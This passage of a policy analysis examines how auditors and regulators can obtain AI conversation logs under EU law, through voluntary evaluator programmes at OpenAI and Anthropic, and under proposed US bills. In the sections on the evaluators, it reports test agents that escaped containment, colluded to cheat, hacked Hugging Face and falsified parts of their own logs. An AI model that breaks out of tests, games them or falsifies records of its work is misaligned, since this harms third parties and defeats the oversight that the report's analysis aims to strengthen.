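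Conversations should count as data too. Recital 13 lists histories of what individuals saw and did on a service as examples, and ChatGPT's closest equivalents are its answers and the user's prompts. But the list doesn't mention private conversations, and OpenAI could argue that statistics would be less intrusive, as it did against the newspapers. The psychologist would need to explain why a classifier can't replace reading the conversations. One reason is that advice to skip breakfast may be harmless to one person and dangerous to another who mentioned fainting four messages earlier.

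The request would still have to be proportionate. The coordinator might order OpenAI to put five million conversations from EU users into a secure environment, where software would pick out those about weight loss. If it found 50,000, the psychologist could read a random 500. If 15 of those contained dangerous advice, the psychologist could be 95% confident that the share among all 50,000 was between about 2% and 5%. This would be a useful estimate, obtained by reading only one in 10,000 of the original conversations. The software could miss some relevant conversations, such as one in which a teenager writes about "getting ready for summer" without mentioning weight.

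OpenAI would struggle to argue that such a sample was technically impossible, because it has already produced 20 million conversations for the newspapers. But it might no longer have some of the most relevant conversations, because a teenager who is ashamed of one, or afraid that a parent will read it, may delete it.

Rare failures would be harder to study because the researcher would need millions of conversations to have a good chance of seeing one. A request that large is harder to justify as proportionate when nobody knows whether the failure exists. Software could search the sample first, but only for failures that somebody has thought to describe.

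Some failures that interest AI auditors fit the list of systemic risks better than others. A study of people using ChatGPT to write phishing emails would come under illegal content, but a study of whether the model reports its own work honestly has no obvious category. For the second study, a researcher could perhaps rely on consumer protection, which Article 34 includes among the fundamental rights at risk, but would have to show a pattern that affects many people.

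Researchers probably couldn't obtain the bookkeeper's record in any case, because the model there works inside an accounting program, which is neither a search engine nor a platform. OpenAI's designation doesn't extend to every product built on its models. The regime doesn't cover other developers' chatbots until the Commission designates them, but it can cover an AI feature that is part of a designated service, such as AI Overviews in Google Search. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports that the Commission takes this view of large AI models generally.

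This coverage may change. *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the Commission asked for evidence for an evaluation of the DSA, which will examine the range of services it covers. A separate category for AI services would let researchers request a chatbot's conversations without having to argue that it is a search engine.

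## Log-keeping and inspection powers in the EU AI Act

Unlike the Data Act, the EU's AI Act (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) requires companies to record data. This requirement covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, but not the general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission can, however, demand information about those models and inspect them.

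### What a high-risk system must record

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review). Under Annex I, AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, can also be high-risk.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to shortlist applicants for nursing jobs. A software company built the tool on a frontier developer's model. The tool rejects an experienced nurse because of a two-year gap in their CV, when they were caring for a parent. In the Act's terms, the software company is the system's "provider" and the hospital is its "deployer".

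Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, helping the provider monitor the system after selling it, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. Article 12 lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people from camera images. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result.

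For the hospital's tool, somebody has to work out the contents from the three purposes. The table gives one reading.

| Part of the record | Would Article 12 require it? |
|---|---|
| Time and model version | Very probably, because nobody could trace a fault or a modification without them |
| The CV and the tool's instructions | Unclear; Article 12 expressly requires input data only for biometric matches |
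| Reasoning trace | Probably not |
| Tool call that moves the application to a "rejected" folder | Probably |
| Output | The rejection, but perhaps not the explanation |
| Safety flag | Probably, if it warns of a risk to applicants |

A log that contained only "application 4127, score 38, rejected" might therefore comply, though an auditor could not tell from it that the gap in the CV caused the rejection. A log-access law meant to help auditors should list the required fields for every system it covers, as Article 12 does for biometric systems.

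### Six months of logs, from December 2027

Providers must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, which is about six times as long as OpenAI's default retention period for API traffic in 2025. If the tool rejected the nurse on 10 January 2028, the log would have to exist until at least 10 July. If she complained in August, it might already have been deleted.

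Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the six-month minimum. A company that wanted to delete logs sooner might cite the GDPR's limit on retention. That argument seems weak, because complying with Article 19 is a purpose for keeping the logs. It would be stronger for deleting details that Article 12 doesn't require, such as the full text of the CV.

Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. The frontier developer is neither the provider nor the deployer of the shortlisting tool. If the software company uses the model through an API, the reasoning trace may exist only on the developer's servers, and the developer can delete it whenever its contract and privacy law allow. The developer would have to keep logs under Article 19 only if it sold a high-risk system itself, such as a recruitment product.

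National authorities can see a provider's logs if they make a reasoned request, under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*. Article 21 doesn't give the nurse or an auditor this right. But these articles don't stop the hospital from showing its own copy to an auditor, as long as the GDPR permits it. A willing deployer would then have at least six months of records to share, which the Data Act doesn't guarantee.

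None of this applies yet. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus became law while the data part was still being negotiated. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the AI part entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for Annex III systems were due to start. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products on 2 August 2028. Until then, the hospital can use a shortlisting tool that keeps no logs, unless another law requires them.

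### The Commission's powers over general-purpose models

A general-purpose model is not automatically high-risk, because the classification depends on a system's intended use. The bookkeeper's accounting program is also unlikely to be high-risk, so the AI Act would not require anyone to log its four emails. For the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", Article 55 requires developers to document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. This creates a record of failures the developer has noticed, but an auditor would also want to find those the developer missed.

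Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, may request the documentation that the Act already requires, or "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the developer complies. It must state the purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office, can also prompt a request for information the panel needs for its own work.

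If the developer's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, even if it does not suspect the developer of a breach. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and may demand access to the model through APIs or other technical means, including source code.

The European Commission followed with detailed rules in July 2026, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. Access may include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. It may match or exceed the access that the developer's own employees have. The Data Act's equal-quality rule has a similar aim but covers only data, while these rules also cover the model.

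The Commission may also require the developer to turn off any logging of the evaluators' access, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. This hides the evaluators' suspicions from the developer better than the Data Act's limits on tracking would, but it could leave no record of an evaluator's misconduct. A log-access law could instead have a third party keep the access records.

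A developer that withholds information, gives misleading answers or refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

Under Articles 91 and 92, a developer cannot refuse to disclose information on the ground that doing so would damage its business. Article 78 requires the Commission to keep trade secrets and source code confidential, request only data it strictly needs, store the data securely and delete it when it is no longer needed. Under the July rules, experts must make similar commitments, and the Commission must check their security before appointing them.

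### Whether "information" includes conversations

Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that its filter blocks 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks, and the AI Office wants to check this against 50,000 randomly chosen conversations. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions logs, so the AI Office's right to see those conversations depends on how a court would read "information" and "access to the model".

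In ordinary language, "any additional information" is broad enough to include conversation logs. The sample also seems necessary, because the developer's own documents can't show whether its figure is right. The developer could reply that the phrase follows a reference to documentation and so means more material of that kind. It could add that Articles 12, 19 and 21 mention logs by name, so the legislators would probably have named them in Article 91 too if they had meant to include them.

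The broad reading seems better, since the narrow one would leave the Commission dependent on the developer's account of its compliance. The developer could still challenge the size of the sample. Because Article 78 limits requests to strictly necessary data, the AI Office would need to explain why 5,000 conversations wouldn't be enough. A permanent feed of all logs would be much harder to justify, even though the European Commission's July rules provide for sharing information in real time.

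"Access to the model" is a weaker basis for obtaining logs. An evaluator with access to a model can give it new prompts, but records of its past conversations with other people aren't part of the model. The July rules help the AI Office a little, because some employees can search logs and the hosting infrastructure may store them. But the aim stated in the same rules is access to "all the elements of the general-purpose AI model", and an implementing regulation can't extend the Act it implements. It would be safer to request the logs under Article 91 and then let the experts appointed under Article 92 analyse them.

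Privacy law could still be an obstacle, because some of the 50,000 conversations will contain health data or other special categories of personal data. Article 91 does not address the GDPR's conditions for such data, unlike the Digital Services Act's rules on researchers' access. A developer could argue that Article 78's general confidentiality duties are not the specific safeguards that the GDPR requires.

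The logs may also be gone before the Commission requests them, because a developer may delete a conversation after 30 days, while the Commission has five years to fine a developer for a breach. Neither article expressly suspends deletion, though a developer that destroyed logs after receiving a request for them would risk a fine for an incomplete answer. The July rules allow urgent interim measures, which could perhaps include an order to preserve logs. But the Commission would first need prima facie evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage, and that evidence might exist only in the logs.

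### The first requests

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Agence Europe counted more than 30 recipients. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the questions concerned security, independent external testing and monitoring after release.

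More requests followed in October, after AI agents had broken out of tests during the summer. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three organisations. The two companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

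In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, but a Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The published accounts of these requests describe questions about incidents and safety practices. They don't mention a demand for deployment logs or an evaluation under Article 92, so nobody has yet tested how far either power extends.

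The incidents have also raised the legal question of whether the Act covers models still in testing. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, sees no consensus on this, because the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. If Gori's doubts are justified, the records of a dangerous model that a developer uses only internally could be inaccessible under the AI Act, as they mostly are under the Data Act.

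Developers have also made promises in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which they can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Among the commitments in its safety and security chapter, Soares mentions reassessing risks after serious incidents, reporting cyber incidents and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code. Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed in summer 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way.

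These commitments rely on the developer to notice and report incidents. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an incident in May, in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Someone with independent access to the logs might have found out about the incident sooner.

### Whether auditors should have their own right

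The AI Act gives authorities and the experts they appoint access to deployment logs. An auditor the Commission has not appointed can't request them, even with strong evidence of a problem and the skills to investigate it.

Much of the case for changing this concerns capacity. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If each of them read 200 conversations a day for 220 days a year, together they would read about 1.6 million. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day produces that many in 23 minutes. Software can do most of the searching, but people have to decide what to search for and check the results for more than 30 companies.

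In an open letter to EU leaders, described in Uuk's November newsletter, two members of the European Parliament, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories write that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. They are asking for a stronger regulator rather than a right for private auditors, but outside auditors could supply some of the missing capacity.

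The Commission could answer that it can already hire experts to study logs. The July rules let it keep a standing list and appoint people from it without a new selection procedure each time. With enough money, it could have several teams studying logs at once without new legislation. The developer could raise concerns about an expert's independence, competence or diligence but could not veto the appointment.

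Appointed experts would still depend on the Commission, which decides whether to open an evaluation and what it should examine. The Commission may have reasons to wait, such as a trade dispute with the United States or a shortage of staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The experts are also bound by professional secrecy, and the July rules don't give them a right to publish their findings, whereas researchers under the Digital Services Act must publish theirs.

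Auditor independence is hard to ensure under both approaches. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contract the expert has had with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. Since several of the few capable evaluators work for developers, a strict reading of this rule could exclude most of the people with the right skills. A statutory right might reduce this problem over time, because an auditor with a legal right to logs would not need a developer's permission, though it would still need someone other than the developer to pay for the work.

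The main argument against a new right is privacy. Each additional organisation that holds private conversations could leak them, and people who use a chatbot have not agreed to let private bodies read what they wrote. The Commission must give reasons for its requests, and developers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. Private auditors would have no comparable duties unless the law created them, and supervising the auditors would then take up some of the capacity they were supposed to add.

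It is also early to conclude that the existing powers are inadequate, since the Commission has had them for only four months. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic would probably show whether the Commission is willing to demand logs and whether the companies still have them. But an investigation can take years, and developers will go on deleting logs in the meantime.

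## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and US bills to compel access

A frontier developer has already let outside researchers read some of its internal logs, though they had no legal right to see them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Less than three weeks later, while still investigating, OpenAI invited three researchers to its offices to study the agents' records.

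### Six days at OpenAI's offices

The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They had six days to answer seven agreed questions about how the agents behaved. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. The agents found a way to communicate and searched together for ways to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

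The researchers saw about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It invited the researchers back for a second visit after they asked how it had compiled the data, and for a third, with a fuller set of transcripts, after they pointed out gaps. If OpenAI had sent the files only once, the gaps would have stayed in the final report.

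Even if all three had read for eight hours a day, they would have had less than seven minutes for each transcript, and the transcripts were extremely long. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. The work used roughly $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript. Few independent auditors could afford that, so a right to read logs may be of little use without a computing budget.

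In roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had falsified part of the log, though only on a small scale. Auditors would benefit from comparing transcripts with records that agents are less able to change, such as a cloud provider's network traffic data.

Some questions stayed open. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that the researchers could not query the main model involved. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it any more either. Without the model, nobody could change one detail of the task and see whether its agents would still attack. The inquiry mostly covered the week of 7 to 13 July. It left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise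 of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the question of why training had produced agents that behaved like this. The researchers also had no mandate to check OpenAI's own account of the incident. (OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but as an adviser to the company.)

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The researchers quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private report to the company. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. According to METR, OpenAI made no other redactions that were important to the conclusions, except those disclosed in the report.

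METR took no payment for the work. It admits that it wanted to avoid discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

The records came from agents taking a test, so the researchers didn't need to read customers' conversations. The inquiry is therefore useful evidence of how a developer protects its secrets from auditors, but it provides almost no evidence of how a developer would protect its users' privacy.

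### METR's access to Anthropic

In October, Anthropic made a broader arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a METR team, which will publish the results of its risk assessments. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture and the biological-risk organisation SecureBio, get less access and weaker rights to publish.

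Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is generous, because METR is there with Anthropic's consent, while bank examiners have legal powers and a bank can't make them leave.

Employee-like access doesn't necessarily include customers' conversations, because developers usually restrict which employees may read them. The METR team could learn a lot about how Anthropic's staff use Claude internally but still see few of the messages the public sends to it.

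Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to read this material and then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public, which works only if the evidence remains after redaction.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, assessed Anthropic's claim that in July the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developer didn't intend, was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic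 had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers who haven't seen those examples can't judge whether METR's lower opinion is fair.

The problem was larger in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts might have read it differently.

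Anthropic did not use its redaction rights to hide disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and Anthropic had not accepted that they had.

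### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee level" access to OpenAI too. The company announced a first phase with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The programme looks much more restrictive than what Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme falls short of the promise, but welcomes it because the partners are credible and nobody forced OpenAI to invite them.

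| Evaluator | What it will examine | Records it gets | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research (six people, four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected training data, test results, monitoring systems and behaviour that the monitors flagged | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records, for that run only | Its own findings, after redaction |
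| Transluce (six weeks from early December) | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture problems such as deception | Many transcripts from past training and test runs, with raw reasoning from a handful of models | One report, after redaction, with no results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Model internals | Some lessons; its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

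OpenAI's first assessments focus on models in training and internal use, so none of the four evaluators is likely to see a record like the bookkeeper's. Apollo Research might still see some users' words, because OpenAI trains on consumer chats unless the user opts out. But the announced terms mostly concern the company's secrets. Transluce's, for example, let OpenAI request redactions of "intellectual property and other non-public information" and contain no separate rules for personal data. If OpenAI opened customers' conversations to these organisations, it would need a second set of terms, which might rely on tools like Clio that summarise chats without exposing them.

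Apollo Research has negotiated an unusual rule under which it can publish what OpenAI staff tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined, but it can report the outage only if it finds other evidence, such as a gap in the monitor's records. Logs can therefore allow an evaluator on these terms to publish what staff have told it without the company's confirmation. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

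*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, screening them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and decides whether to grant requests for further access. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will receive the full, unredacted report.

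The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most. Transluce may test at least one such model, and an internal-only model was the main one involved in the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found another internal-only model to be dangerous, the board committee would learn of it but the public would not.

Goodfire is the least like an auditor. It will help OpenAI's researchers debug training, a role Mowshowitz compares to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

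*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI can ask evaluators to delay publication, and that its September principles for assessors included time to fix problems before a report appears. A delay is sensible for a security hole that others could exploit, but harder to defend for a finding about how a model generally behaves, because OpenAI could replace the model in the meantime and then call the finding out of date.

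Transluce's agreement lasts six weeks and Apollo Research's lasts four months. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Transluce's published terms don't specify whether either side can end the pilot early. In practice, OpenAI hardly needs a right to end it early, since it can refuse further access or decline to renew.

### What evaluators ask for

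On 29 September, seven weeks before announcing its own pilot, Apollo Research called for more access than the pilot gave it. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's, because testing a finished model shortly before release has three problems. The test comes too late, since a model can do serious harm inside the company long before release. It also doesn't measure other things the risk depends on, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model runs. Finally, the model may recognise the test. Only the last problem is about the model itself, and logs of internal use would help with all three.

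In November, Apollo accepted scoped access instead. It treated the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". METR and Transluce have obtained similar rights. Transluce will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for minimum operating conditions. Such disclosure lets readers give less weight to a weak audit but doesn't strengthen the audit itself.

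The Decoder reports that METR wants developers to log misbehaviour by agents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the investigation. METR also wants the investigators to get the models involved, full transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. In the Hugging Face inquiry, investigators received many transcripts and answers from staff, but not the main model.

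Cotra, who took part in that inquiry, doubts that better access for a few evaluators is enough. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity, argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Financial auditors can certify accounts because accountants agree on how to count money, but an AI evaluator's verdict is closer to an expert opinion, which other experts need the evidence to challenge.

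This is a strong argument against the redactions in METR's November assessment. It is much weaker for customers' logs, because the evidence is private conversations that nobody should publish. An auditor could release rates, test methods and invented examples that resemble the real ones. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Researchers who aren't allowed to see the logs can't repeat an auditor's reading of them, though they can repeat a test of a released model.

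### How far data and compute can replace access

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure what an auditor gains from different resources. They simulated the auditor with a small neural network, called a probe, which they trained to perform an audit task. They varied the probe's size, the number of queries it could make and its level of access to the audited model. At the lowest level, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level gave it the scores behind the answer, and further levels gave it the model's hidden layers, the intermediate steps of its calculation, starting with those nearest the output.

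For each combination of resources, they kept the best result from a range of probe designs, then connected the combinations that did equally well. If an auditor with more access but less data than another did just as well, the two resources could substitute for each other.

| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Size of probe (parameters) | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Data and compute |
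| Detect when a developer reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access, especially to early layers |
| Tell a model's lies from its honest replies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | The first hidden layer opened; data and compute helped modestly |

The lie detectors were also tested on kinds of lies that were not included in their training. Deeper access sometimes did not help with these lies, but more compute still did.

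The study did not test access to logs, though Goyal and colleagues mention logs as a resource that others could add. Two of the three tasks used small classifiers, which are far simpler than a frontier model. A better probe might do more with the same resources, so the results are a lower bound on what an auditor can achieve.

Still, logs would probably fit the first task well. Suppose a hospital's shortlisting tool accepts 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another. With 50 applicants from each group, the margin of error on that 15-point gap is about 19 points, so the auditor can't be confident the gap is real. With 5,000 from each, the margin falls to about 2 points. A large deployment log already contains those decisions, so the auditor could measure the gap without inspecting the model's internals.

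For the second task, logs might help auditors only if they can trust them. A developer willing to report false responses could also supply false logs, so auditors have a reason to collect the records themselves or compare them with copies held by customers.

A developer that refuses to reveal its model's inner workings could therefore offer more data or computing time, but this would help with only some questions. An auditor could not tell from any number of payment reminders whether the bookkeeper's model recognized that it was breaking an instruction. The auditor would need the reasoning trace or access to the model's hidden layers.

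### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which is law. The publication Transformer compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

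The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would expand access the most because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would be more like bank examiners than METR's team is, since a developer couldn't decline to renew their arrangement. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could then sue and obtain logs through discovery, as the newspapers did from OpenAI. Developers might respond by keeping good logs to defend themselves, or by keeping as few as the law allowed.

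Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The model has no customers at that point, so the relevant records come from tests and internal use. These records contain fewer private conversations from outsiders than customer logs do, and a regulator who read them might have had warning of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face. An approval system is less suited to problems that emerge only after release, unless the regulator can get customer logs later.

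Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the bill, evaluators could compare a developer's conduct with its own claims, which is useful, but a developer could protect itself by claiming less.

All three proposals rely mainly on a government regulator, which makes them closer to the EU's AI Act than to the Data Act. An evaluator such as Transluce would benefit only if the regulator appointed it or a final law gave it rights of its own.

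Existing US law would already give some protection to logs that a federal agency obtained. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold confidential business information from people who request documents. Because the Trade Secrets Act mainly binds federal employees, a new law or a contract would have to impose the same duty on a private evaluator working for the agency.

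Personal data has weaker protection. The federal Privacy Act of 1974 covers records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or another identifier, so it might not cover coded conversations that evaluators search by topic, even if someone could identify the people in them from the text. The United States also has no general equivalent of the GDPR that would make Congress justify reading about the Latin teacher's illness. Lawmakers would have to write such safeguards into the bill, including limits on how long the agency may keep full text and who may read it.

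The Constitution also limits how the government can demand records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotels had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing a penalty. A developer could make the same argument against a law that let inspectors read any log immediately. The review could be quick, and the developer could be barred from deleting logs until it ended.

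### When disclosure of a secret requires compensation

Developers would probably also rely on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that trade secrets can count as property for this purpose.

Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides. The agency could use the data when it considered competitors' applications, and could disclose some of it to the public. The court asked whether Monsanto had reasonably expected confidentiality when it submitted each set of data, which depended on the law at the time.

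| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then provided | Could disclosure or use be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise of confidentiality | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | A promise to protect data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| From 1 October 1978 | Clear notice of how the agency could use and disclose the data | No |

In the last period, Monsanto knew the conditions and accepted them in exchange for permission to sell its products. Where there was a taking, Monsanto could claim compensation from the government but could not stop the programme.

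The ruling leaves Congress considerable room to open logs to auditors. Showing a reasoning trace to an evaluator who must keep it confidential takes little from the developer. Publishing the trace, or giving it to a competitor that could use it for distillation, would be much legally riskier for the government. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court drew on *Monsanto* to strike down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette makers' secret ingredient lists.

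A law that covered only logs created after it took effect would give developers notice, as Monsanto had from 1978. If it also covered logs from 2025, developers could argue that they had kept those records expecting them to stay secret. A regulator would be in the weakest position if it promised confidentiality to get a company's cooperation and later published the material.

Permission to release a chatbot is less clearly a benefit that the government can grant in exchange for secrets. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat the sale of raisins as a special government benefit, and contrasted it with a licence to sell dangerous pesticides. Under an approval system like the one in the MONITOR Act, the government would argue that advanced AI resembles pesticides. That argument would be harder to make for a model that the developer never plans to release,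 such as the prototype in the Hugging Face incident, because the developer would not be asking for permission.

A business customer whose source code appears in a log could bring its own claim. It wouldn't have received a licence in return for its secret, and might not know that an auditor had read it. The government could answer that the customer chose to use the model after the law had given auditors access to some logs, but this would be convincing only if developers had told their customers about that access.
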